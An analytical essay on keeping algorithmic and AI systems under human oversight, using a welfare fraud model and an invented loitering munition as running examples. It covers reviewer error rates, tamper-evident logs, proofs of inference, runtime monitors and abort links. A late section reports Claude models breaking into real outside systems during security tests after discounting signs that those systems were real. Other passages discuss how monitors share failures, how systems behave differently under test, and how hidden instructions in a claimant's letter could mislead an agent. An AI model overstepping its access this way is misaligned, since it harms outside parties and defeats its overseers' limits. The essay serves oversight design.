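The reviewer will also reject some correct recommendations. Each day there are 9 wrong recommendations and 291 correct ones. If the reviewer rejects a share d of the wrong ones and a share r of the correct ones, review removes 9d errors a day and adds 291r. A reviewer who rejects 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations removes 6.3 errors a day, so review reduces the total only if r is below about 2.2 per cent. If r is 5 per cent, the reviewer adds 14.6 errors and the daily total rises from 9 to about 17.

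The same arithmetic applies to the invented munition contract, which requires operators to reject 90 per cent of wrong proposals and approve 90 per cent of correct ones. With 300 proposals and a 3 per cent error rate, operators who only just met both standards would stop eight wrong attacks and 29 correct ones. A ministry might accept that, since missing a military target usually matters less than bombing civilians. It should worry more that one in five proposals in the simulator was wrong, because operators who have learned to expect that many errors may be less alert when only one proposal in 33 is wrong.

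### Green's objection

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green objects to all three approaches because most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably correct algorithms. Green also argues that requiring human oversight gives false reassurance, which lets agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to improve or reject.

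In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, but it upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green replies that a score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, it has to be good enough for that purpose.

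Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the human reviewer. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it. If such a tool causes harm, an agency can blame the caseworker who approved the recommendation, even though managers chose the tool and the supplier designed it.

This is a convincing case against assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. In the bird experiment and the beer reviews, people and models together did better than either alone. Green accepts that better design may help, but would require agencies to prove it before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to test how people perform with it, first laypeople and then the staff who will use it, and submit the results for public approval. Some tools would remain objectionable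 to some people even if human review were perfect. If an officer caught every false match, mass face-matching would be more accurate, but people who oppose mass surveillance would still object to it.

### Testing the reviewer

An agency that keeps human review can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors, without knowing the right answer to every file. Suppose the welfare office adds six recommendations a day that it knows to be wrong, and the reviewer catches 84 of the 120 planted over 20 days. The detection rate is then about 70 per cent, with a margin of roughly eight points either way. If the reviewer also catches 126 real errors in that time, there were probably about 180 in total, of which about 54 got through.

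If the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, the estimate will overstate how well the reviewer catches mistakes. The office also cannot plant types of error that nobody has thought of. It must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them, which would be vital if the recommendations were targets.

Forcing reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation has more experimental support. It seemed to help in the flat-pricing study, and Green cites two other experiments in which it improved results. If a reviewer judged all 300 claims unaided, got 90 per cent right and made mistakes unrelated to the model's, the two would disagree on about 37 claims, including eight of the model's nine errors. A second official could then study those 37 files, in which more than one in five recommendations is wrong, instead of all 300, in which one in 33 is. In practice the same difficult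 files will often mislead both the reviewer and the model, so the comparison would miss more of the model's errors. The method also takes longer, because 30 seconds may be enough to approve a recommendation but not to decide a claim.

That is a reason to limit each reviewer's workload. At two minutes a file, 300 files would take ten hours, so the office would need at least two reviewers. It could find a sensible limit by planting errors in the files, varying the workload, and seeing when reviewers start to miss more of them. If a rule requires human review but sets no limit, a manager can undermine the review by sending more files.

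Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, but they are easily misread. British and European data protection guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are really automated. But a perfect reviewer in the welfare office would overrule only the 3 per cent of recommendations that are wrong. Someone who rejected nine files a day at random would have the same override rate but catch a real error only about once every four days. Override records are more useful for comparing groups, and Green recommends checking them for racial disparities. To find out whether the overrides are right, the office still needs to plant errors or carefully recheck a sample.

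### Proven reliability instead of explanation

If explanations rarely help reviewers catch errors, an agency could stop asking for them and instead require proof that the system works. People rely on many medicines whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have measured their effects. Similarly, a supplier would test the model on thousands of cases with known answers, and the agency would use it only if the error rate was low enough for the stakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a reviewer who is less accurate than the model tends to make its decisions worse, which strengthens this argument.

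Green argues that software could make a decision largely or entirely by itself if the decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. Where discretion matters, people should remain in charge however accurate the algorithm is. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy only if it tests well and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development.

Test results apply only to cases like those in the test. If a model makes no errors in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for cases from the same source. Suppose the welfare model's 3 per cent error rate comes from last year's claims, and a change in the law makes one claim in ten unlike anything in the test. If the model gets 40 per cent of the new claims wrong, its overall error rate will be

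0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%

The reviewer now faces 20 errors a day instead of nine, and the supplier's certificate still gives the old figure. The problem is worse in war, because an enemy has every reason to create conditions that the tests left out. The radar networks that recognised vehicles largely by the ground around them could have passed any test on familiar terrain.

Explanations exposed the flaws in the radar networks and the newsgroup classifier. They help testers more than reviewers, because a tester has time to follow up a suspicious explanation with further experiments, while an operator reviewing the output has only 20 seconds. Claimants are also owed reasons for a decision, and reliability figures cannot replace those reasons. Being told that the system is right 97 per cent of the time does not help someone who was wrongly refused a benefit.

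The flat-pricing experiments suggest that warning reviewers about an unusual case helps them more than explaining the model. On a real flat with two bathrooms and one bedroom, people who used the model made worse estimates than people who had no model, and those who also saw its formula did worse still. Among people who could see the formula, a note that a flat was unusual helped more than the formula did. Software can produce a similar warning by measuring how far a new case lies from those in the test, and the agency can then send that case to someone with the time to decide it without the model's answer. The warning can fail when a case differs from the test cases in an important way that the software doesn't measure.

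## What records let an outsider reconstruct and check a decision?

When a reviewer lets an error through, the next person with a chance to find it is often an outsider, such as a claimant's lawyer, an auditor or an accident investigator. Outsiders weren't there when the system made its recommendation, so they depend on records. Those records must contain enough to reconstruct the decision, and the outsider needs a reason to believe that nobody has changed them since.

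### What a usable record holds

The EU's AI Act spells out the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. A fuller record would cover the items below, shown for the invented fraud model and loitering munition.

| Item | Fraud model | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claimant's file as it stood that day | Sensor images, position, height |
| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights and software | The same |
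| Data versions | Training set, lookup tables | Training set, target list, maps |
| Settings | Threshold of 0.80 | Threshold, permitted area, time limit |
| Output | Score of 0.83 | Proposed target, location, score |
| What the operator saw | The screen, including any explanation | The video as it reached the screen |
| What the operator did | Opened an investigation, read no other document | Approved the dive, did not zoom in |
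| Times | Each step | Each step, on synchronised clocks |

A record of what the operator saw is easy to overlook. If the munition stores a sharp image but its radio link delivers a blurred one, an investigator with only the stored image might blame the operator for missing a bus that was never visible on the screen. Synchronized clocks matter too, because if the aircraft's clock and the ground station's differ by ten seconds, nobody can tell whether the operator approved the dive before or after the bus drove into view.

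### Why replay can fail

With such a record, an investigator can attempt a replay by running the recorded input through the recorded model and checking whether the output matches the logged one. A match is good evidence that the logged output is genuine. The investigator can then change the input and run the model again. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) uses generated variations of a recorded scene to judge after the fact whether an autonomous agent acted intentionally.

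An outsider cannot rerun a decision if the model that made it no longer exists. An agency may retrain its fraud model every few months and overwrite the old weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name without telling anyone. Someone therefore has to keep the old weights and the software that ran them for as long as people can appeal the model's decisions.

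The input may also be lost, for example when a loitering munition explodes and destroys its memory. The munition could transmit its footage first, but 40 minutes of video at five megabits a second comes to 1.5 gigabytes, and the enemy may be jamming the link. A more realistic requirement would be for the munition to send the few frames each proposal is based on before the operator can approve it.

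A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random sequence used to pick tokens, and reusing it removes some of this variation, but answers can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of the remaining variation to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers.

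The order of addition matters because computers round after each step. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,000, since 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,010. Rounding differences inside a model are much smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers to thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's models diverged at only a few token positions. Even one such divergence could change the outcome of a draft decision if it fell on a word like "refuse".

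Engineers can make a model produce identical output for the same input, but this slows processing. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got the same text in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model in 2025, but lost about 61.5 per cent of its throughput. Another team later cut the loss to about 34 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed size, and *LLM-42* (2026) makes only selected requests repeatable, so an agency would need to accept slower processing only for requests that lead to decisions.

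Without such measures, an investigator can still rerun the case 100 times. If the model refuses the claim in 55 of those runs, the investigator learns that a refusal was only slightly more likely than not, though the reruns don't confirm the original refusal.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

The office may also have edited its log after a complaint. Tamper-evident logs make such edits detectable by using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a slight change produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

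Suppose the welfare office logs three claims, with scores of 0.62, 0.83 and 0.41. For each entry, the log computes a toy hash by multiplying the previous hash by 37, adding the new score as a whole number (0.62 becomes 62) and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. After an appeal, someone at the office changes the second score to 0.78, which is below the threshold, to make it look as if a clerk opened the investigation unprompted.

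| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after tampering | Hash after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 062 | 62 | 062 |
| 2 | 83 | 377 | 78 | 372 |
| 3 | 41 | 990 | 41 | 805 |

On the day of the decisions, the office had sent the last hash, 990, to an inspector. The inspector now recalculates the chain from the log, gets 805 and knows that something has changed. If the office had sent all three hashes, the inspector could also see that the second entry was the first to change. With the toy function, it is easy to find a second input that has the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes and for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

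The inspector needs a copy of the hashes because an office that kept them to itself could change the score, recalculate every later hash and present a chain that looks intact. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes the same weakness in logs that an operator runs alone, and suggests depositing the hashes with an outside timestamping service or a public ledger.

A Merkle tree does the same job but makes single entries quicker to check. The office hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. With three entries, it combines the hashes of the first two and then combines the result with the third. To show the second claimant that the log contains her entry, the office gives her the entry and the hashes of the other two. She recalculates the root and compares it with the published one, without seeing anyone else's file. In a log of a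 million entries, the proof would need only 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an estimate of 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events, and notes that the web's security certificates already rely on public logs of this kind.

None of this helps with events that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the agent software's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. One authentic entry can therefore prove that a system broke a rule, but a log with no violations proves little unless an independent party would have recorded one.

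One remedy is to give the other party a copy. *AUDITA* (2026) traces the idea to PeerReview, a system in which computers sign every message they exchange, so that the signed messages can prove what a faulty computer sent and clear a correct one. A welfare office could print a log number and a hash on each decision letter, but this would not cover claimants whom the model flagged but who never got a letter.

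### Proving that a secret rule was followed

An intact log shows which score the office recorded, but outsiders can't confirm that the approved model produced it unless they can run the model. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). It starts with a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The office hashes its rule together with a secret random number and publishes the result. Nobody can read the rule from the hash, and the random number stops people from guessing simple rules and testing each guess. Later, the office can reveal both, and anyone can check that they match. The full scheme has four steps:

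1. Before any claims arrive, the office publishes a commitment A to its rule.
2. For each claim, it publishes a commitment B to the input and a commitment C to the result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the input in B, gives the result in C.
4. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the office to open all three.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration involves a colour-blind man with a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. A woman who can see the colours says each time whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the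 colours differ, but he hasn't learned which ball is red. Proofs about software use equations instead of balls, but they also rely on random challenges that a cheat would almost certainly fail.

Because every claimant's proof refers to the same commitment A, the office cannot secretly apply a special rule to one of them, or write the rule after seeing the files. Kroll and colleagues applied the scheme to the lottery that awards up to 50,000 American immigrant visas a year, which some applicants suspect of being rigged. The random seed there must also come from a source the organisers cannot control. This guards against insiders such as the employee of an American lottery association whom a court convicted of installing software on the machine that drew the numbers.

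The proof can also show that the rule has certain properties, for example that it would have given the same result if the claimant's recorded sex were different. That would not rule out a model that infers sex from first names.

### What such proofs cost for neural networks

Proving a rule of a few lines takes little computation, but a neural network requires billions of multiplications, and the proof has to account for all of them. The figures below come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

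| System | Weights in the model | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| zkLLM (2024), as measured in 2026 | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second |

Sable and FlashProve each run on a single graphics chip. Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times. If the welfare office used Sable for 300 cases of that length a day, it would pay about $19 a day and use one chip for almost eight hours. Cost alone is no longer a good reason to refuse such proofs for important decisions.

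Another reason to be careful is that these systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too inconsistent to prove exactly. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions, and scored 1.4 points lower on a general-knowledge test. The office would have to make its decisions with the whole-number version, because the proof wouldn't cover the original.

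Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a proof of this kind would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, which the office would reach in 67 working days. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers a single token, and the system doesn't check random sampling. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic, which led the work, does not promise that the paper, the computer-checked protocol and the running code all match.

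In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes leaving the original model unchanged and checking random samples of its computation. At the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much checking. The method is meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. It is poorly suited to benefit decisions, where changing one word can change the outcome.

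Proofs about training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens, with models of 125 million to 13 billion weights. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so nobody can yet prove in this way what data a large model was trained on.

### Audits and registers

Without proofs, outsiders rely on audits, and what an auditor can establish depends on their access to the system. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can show that an input affects the output. In 2015, for instance, Amit Datta and colleagues changed the gender in simulated browsing profiles and found that this affected which profiles saw advertisements for high-paying jobs, but they could not determine what in the advertising system caused the difference. An auditor with the code and weights can run all the same tests and also use the model's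 structure to decide what to test.

Testing from outside is especially weak against rare or deliberate behaviour. A file with 20 yes-or-no entries has about a million possible versions. If a model misbehaved on just one of them, 10,000 random tests would have about a one per cent chance of finding it. A system can also behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's engine software did when it detected an emissions test. The tested version may not be the one in use. Some American polling places have run updated voting software instead of the version examiners had certified. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs of inference partly as a way to detect substituted models. An auditor could test a model with a published commitment, and the proofs would then show that later decisions came from that model.

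Before anyone can audit a system, they have to know it exists. Several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, listing each one's purpose, supplier and human role, but these have been far from complete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 central government organisations and found about 5 per cent of them in the national register. In Britain, where central departments have had to publish such records since 2024, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 had been published by January 2025. Both registers have since grown. The Dutch figure is more informative than the British one because the auditors made their own count of the systems, which showed how many were missing from the register.

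### When the record has to stay secret

Publishing the complete record of a strike would help the enemy, who could use the munition's target list and threshold to disguise vehicles. The armed forces can instead publish hashes of the records and show the contents only to cleared inspectors or a court. Publishing one hash per strike would still reveal when strikes happen and how many there are. Publishing a single root hash each day, covering all of that day's records, would hide both.

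The same approach works for surveillance. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to secret surveillance orders and prove in zero knowledge that they acted consistently with them. They also calculate joint statistics, such as the total number of orders, without showing each other their own figures. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to secret rules. The public could then confirm that officials followed a rule, but would not know whether the rule was reasonable.

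Surveillance logs are themselves a form of surveillance. To let an auditor check a face match, the police must keep the image of someone who may only have walked past. An office can limit the harm by encrypting each entry with its own key, keeping only the entry's hash in the chain, and destroying the key when the retention period ends. Auditors can still verify the chain after that, but nobody can read the entry. This protects the passer-by but deprives later investigations of evidence, so the retention period should last at least as long as the time allowed for complaints.

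Trade secrets deserve less deference. A supplier can show its model to a court in confidence, as the EU's Court of Justice requires when a company invokes secrecy, or it can use proofs that hide the model's weights. Neither option gives claimants the reasons for their own scores.

### What a record cannot prove

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or wise. Suppose the fraud model adds points for a foreign surname. The office could still commit to the model in advance, prove that it applied the same model to everyone and keep a flawless log. The public would see only valid proofs. But if a court opened the commitment, the claimants would have strong evidence of discrimination.

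A record can also accurately describe a decision based on false information. If a clerk entered someone else's savings in the claimant's file, the proof would confirm that the model processed the wrong figure correctly.

For the munition, the log might show that the operator saw an outlined vehicle and approved the dive after six seconds. A commander or a court would still have to judge whether six seconds was long enough and whether the target justified the risk to people nearby. They might need facts that the weapon did not record, such as whether anyone had told the operator that refugees were using the road that morning.

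## Can a system be kept within set limits and halted by its operator?

A log can show that an operator approved a munition's dive after six seconds, but only after the event. Operating limits and a working abort can prevent the harm. A limit's reliability depends mostly on whether the machine can measure what is being limited. A munition can measure its position, its flying time and the number of shots it has fired, and a police search tool can record which databases it has queried. But a weapon can spare civilians or surrendering soldiers only if it recognises them, and a search tool can restrict officers to lawful searches only if it recognises whether their purpose is lawful.

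### Measuring and recognising

| Limit | What the machine checks | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a ten-kilometre square | Satellite position | The enemy jams or fakes the signal |
| Stop after 40 minutes | Clock | The clock or the fuse breaks |
| Fire at most twice | Counter | The counter or its switch sticks |
| Query only the watchlist | Which passwords the tool holds | Someone gives it another password |
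| Spare civilians | Classifier's score | The classifier takes a civilian for a soldier |
| Spare people who surrender | Classifier's score | The gesture is unlike those in the training data |
| Search only for a lawful purpose | Case number the officer types | The officer types a real number for a private search |

Without relying on the trained model, software can limit where and when a system operates, how many shots it fires and which databases it searches. If a weapon is limited to two shots, for example, a switch can cut power to the trigger after the second, however high the model scores the next target. Clocks and switches do break, but engineers can measure how often and install backups.

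A ban on attacking civilians is only as reliable as the weapon's classifier is at telling civilians from soldiers. If the classifier mistakes 2 per cent of civilians for soldiers and examines 500 civilians in a day, the weapon will wrongly treat about ten of them as permitted targets.

Designers can sometimes replace a limit that requires a system to recognise something with one that only requires it to measure something. For example, a navy might confine an autonomous torpedo to waters closed to civilian shipping. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives a similar rule of thumb, that autonomous weapons are easier to envisage the "cleaner" the battlefield is. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, thinks it would be easier to show that a weapon can identify enemy ships or planes than individual people, and harder still to show that it can judge whether a person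 is a combatant. Even if a weapon is confined to an empty area, someone must still judge before launch that the area is empty and will remain so until the weapon's time limit expires.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that watches a system in operation and takes over or stops it when a limit is near. An influential design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

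- a complex controller, such as a trained model, that performs well but that nobody can fully check;
- a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly, and that may do little more than keep the system safe;
- a decision module that asks, many times a second, whether the simple controller could still keep the system within its limits if the complex one stayed in charge for one more step.

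If the answer is no, the simple controller takes over. The limits then hold even if the trained model is badly wrong, as long as the other two parts work. The builder can also replace the model without rechecking the simple controller.

American F-16 fighters carry a system that works in much the same way, except that it overrides a pilot instead of a trained model. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, since the pilot may have passed out. It intervenes only at almost the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

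This works because height above the ground is measurable and climbing is nearly always safe. A monitor that was meant to prevent attacks on civilians would need a classifier of its own, which might fail on the same images as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses this problem for software security, where AI models increasingly write code and also check it. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes an error in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. If the two chances are independent within each situation, the share of errors that get through is

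E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E is the average over all situations, and Cov, the covariance, is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both.

Multiplying a classifier's error rate by its monitor's miss rate can understate how many errors go uncaught. Suppose a weapon's classifier is wrong 4 per cent of the time and its monitor has a 5 per cent chance of missing an error, both averaged over all images. Multiplying the two gives uncaught errors in 0.2 per cent of decisions. But if a tenth of the images are foggy, the classifier might err on 31 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the clear ones, while the monitor misses 32 per cent of errors in fog and 2 per cent in clear air. The averages are still 4 and 5 per cent, but about 1 per cent of decisions are uncaught errors, five times the estimate.

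Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source. A monitor bought from a different company may still share the model's weaknesses, because both suppliers may have used the same public training data. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that the errors of different language models become more alike as the models improve. A monitor that works on a different principle, such as a radar altimeter checking a camera, is less likely to share the model's weaknesses.

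### Braking before the boundary

A monitor that enforces a geofence must act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose a drone that can hover is flying straight at the boundary at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and responds to the monitor's command after half a second. It travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to slow down and another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least 50 metres before the boundary. At 40 m/s the distance would be 180 metres. A fixed-wing munition cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away. If it has the same response delay and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², its tightest turn at 20 m/s has a radius of 80 metres, and the monitor must act at least 90 metres before the boundary.

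A monitor that waits until the last moment has to brake at full force. Engineers can spread the braking out with a control barrier condition. They first define a safety margin h, which is positive or zero as long as the drone can still stop in time. In this example,

h = d − v² / (2 × 5)

where v is the speed and d is the distance that will be left when the drone responds. They then require that

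dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a rate they choose. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it cannot shrink at all. A drone that starts with a positive margin and obeys the condition will therefore never cross the boundary. With α set to 0.5 per second, a drone still flying at 20 m/s would have to brake as follows:

| Distance to boundary | Margin h | Fastest the margin may shrink | Braking required |
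|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 80 m | 40 m/s | None |
| 90 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | None |
| 70 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 5 m/s² |

The software usually works as a filter. It passes on the trained model's command if the command satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the figures used to calculate it. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40 and overshoots by ten. The builder should therefore use the worst braking and the longest delay that the drone is likely to experience. False satellite signals are a more serious problem. If an enemy uses them to shift the drone's apparent position by 300 metres, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. The drone can compare the satellite position with an estimate from its own motion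 sensors, although that estimate becomes less accurate the longer the drone flies.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can also try to prove that the network itself will never give certain outputs. A formal verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates which outputs are possible. Suppose a network has one unit that computes max(0, 2x − y), where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the weapon fires only above 1.2, no input in those ranges can make it fire, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

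In larger networks these bounds become too wide to be useful, because the verifier treats units as independent when they depend on the same inputs. The verifier can narrow the bounds by handling the cases where a unit's output is zero and where it is positive separately. With 300 units there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so much of the research is about ruling out most of them early.

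In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check 45 networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 hidden units. One property they checked was that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Verifiers have since handled far larger networks. A 2022 international competition for these tools included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though language models can have thousands of times as many.

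Besides size, verifiers face the difficulty of defining the inputs a proof should cover. The collision-avoidance networks take a few numbers, such as distance and heading, so engineers could write "directly ahead and approaching" as a range for each one. Nobody can write a formula for all images of a civilian, so verifiers of image classifiers usually prove something narrower, for example that the label of a particular photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof is useful against an enemy who makes tiny changes to an image, but it doesn't cover larger differences, such as a civilian wearing an unusual coat.

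### Unfamiliar inputs and successful trials

Without a proof, a system may still be able to detect inputs unlike those in its training data. A common method records the network's internal activations on the training images, then measures how far the activations for a new image lie from them. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the weapon does not fire or refers the decision to the operator.

Alarms for unfamiliar images are hard to use when such images are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary images. Out of 10,000 images, it will raise about 509 alarms, of which nine are real. An operator who receives hundreds of false alarms may soon start to ignore them. Detectors can also mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models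 Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a given image was. The models gave pictures of house numbers higher probabilities than the kind of photographs used in training.

Testing gives an upper limit on how often a system fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that. This still allows an average of up to ten failures in 10,000 uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one a minute. Even then,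 trials in a desert would provide little evidence about how the system would perform in a city, and testing would have to start again if the model were retrained.

These numbers suit simple mechanisms better than trained models. A protocol to the CCW, the convention behind the Geneva talks, already sets such a pass mark for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that makes it harmless, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Testing about 3,000 mines with no failures would show that the second limit is met, at 95 per cent confidence. The test conditions are also easier to cover than those for a trained model, because a battery is affected by temperature and age but not by details such as the enemy's clothing, which can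 change a model's output.

### Stopping an attack

A timer or a draining battery needs no operator, but it cannot respond when a bus drives into view. A person can respond only through an abort link, which takes time to work. Suppose the invented munition is diving at 60 m/s and is 240 metres, or four seconds, from its target when the bus appears. The video takes half a second to reach the operator, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the abort signal takes another half second. In the remaining 1.5 seconds, a munition that can swerve at 10 m/s² will move about 11 metres sideways, which may not be enough to spare the passengers. The contract should therefore specify the latest moment at which an abort must still work, and how far from the target the munition must then land.

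The designer also has to decide what the munition does when the enemy jams its radio. If it carries on unless it receives an abort signal, jamming prevents the operator from stopping the attack. If it aborts unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, anyone with a strong enough jammer can defeat it. The second design is safer for civilians, but an armed force that expects constant jamming has little reason to buy it. A compromise is to let the munition finish an attack the operator has already approved, but not start another.

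Some weapons cannot be aborted after launch. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that would use image-recognition software to search for its target where communications are unavailable, and that nobody could overrule once it was launched. Horowitz argues that human judgement is still present because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile, as with existing radar-guided missiles. This reasonably explains who is responsible, but the missile would not be corrigible in flight. Its safety would depend on its limits and on what the commander knew beforehand.

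A weapon is easier to control when its operator is nearby. An operator normally has direct control of the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships since 1980. If more missiles are approaching than a person can handle, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode. Jamming cannot block an operator's control of a gun on the same ship, although a person may still be too slow to stop a mistaken burst.

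An enemy who can imitate the abort signal can disarm the weapon, so a munition should accept only commands that carry a code calculated from a secret key, the munition's own number and a counter. The counter prevents an enemy from replaying a recorded abort command. If each munition has its own key, capturing one doesn't expose the keys of the others. These measures don't protect against jamming, and they also mean that an operator with the wrong key cannot stop the weapon.

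Civilian systems are usually easy to stop, but stopping them may not be safe. A welfare office that shuts down its payment software halfway through the month could leave thousands of people without rent money. The designers should decide in advance what happens after a halt, such as continuing existing payments and having staff handle new claims by hand. Someone outside the system also needs to be able to stop it. Ghanem argues that people should keep this last-resort authority because all of a system's internal checks may have failed or come under an attacker's control.

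### Limits set by instruction

A language model agent often receives its limits as written instructions, such as "do not access any system outside this network". The model processes these instructions as tokens, like the rest of its input. They make forbidden actions less likely, but no separate mechanism blocks those actions. The agent might also have its own reasons to ignore an instruction.

Anthropic's 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes several failures of this kind, in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

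If the test network had been cut off from the internet, the models' beliefs about their surroundings would not have mattered. But a network barrier works only if people set it up correctly, and here they had not. The test software could have tried to reach an outside address at startup and exited if it connected.

A public body can protect itself in a similar way by placing a gateway between an agent and its tools. In the welfare office, the gateway might let the agent open 50 files an hour and save draft letters, but it would hold no password for sending them. Ordinary code would count files and check permissions on every request, so the limits would apply even if hidden instructions in a claimant's letter misled the agent. These checks could not establish whether a draft was fair.

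### The Pentagon and Anthropic

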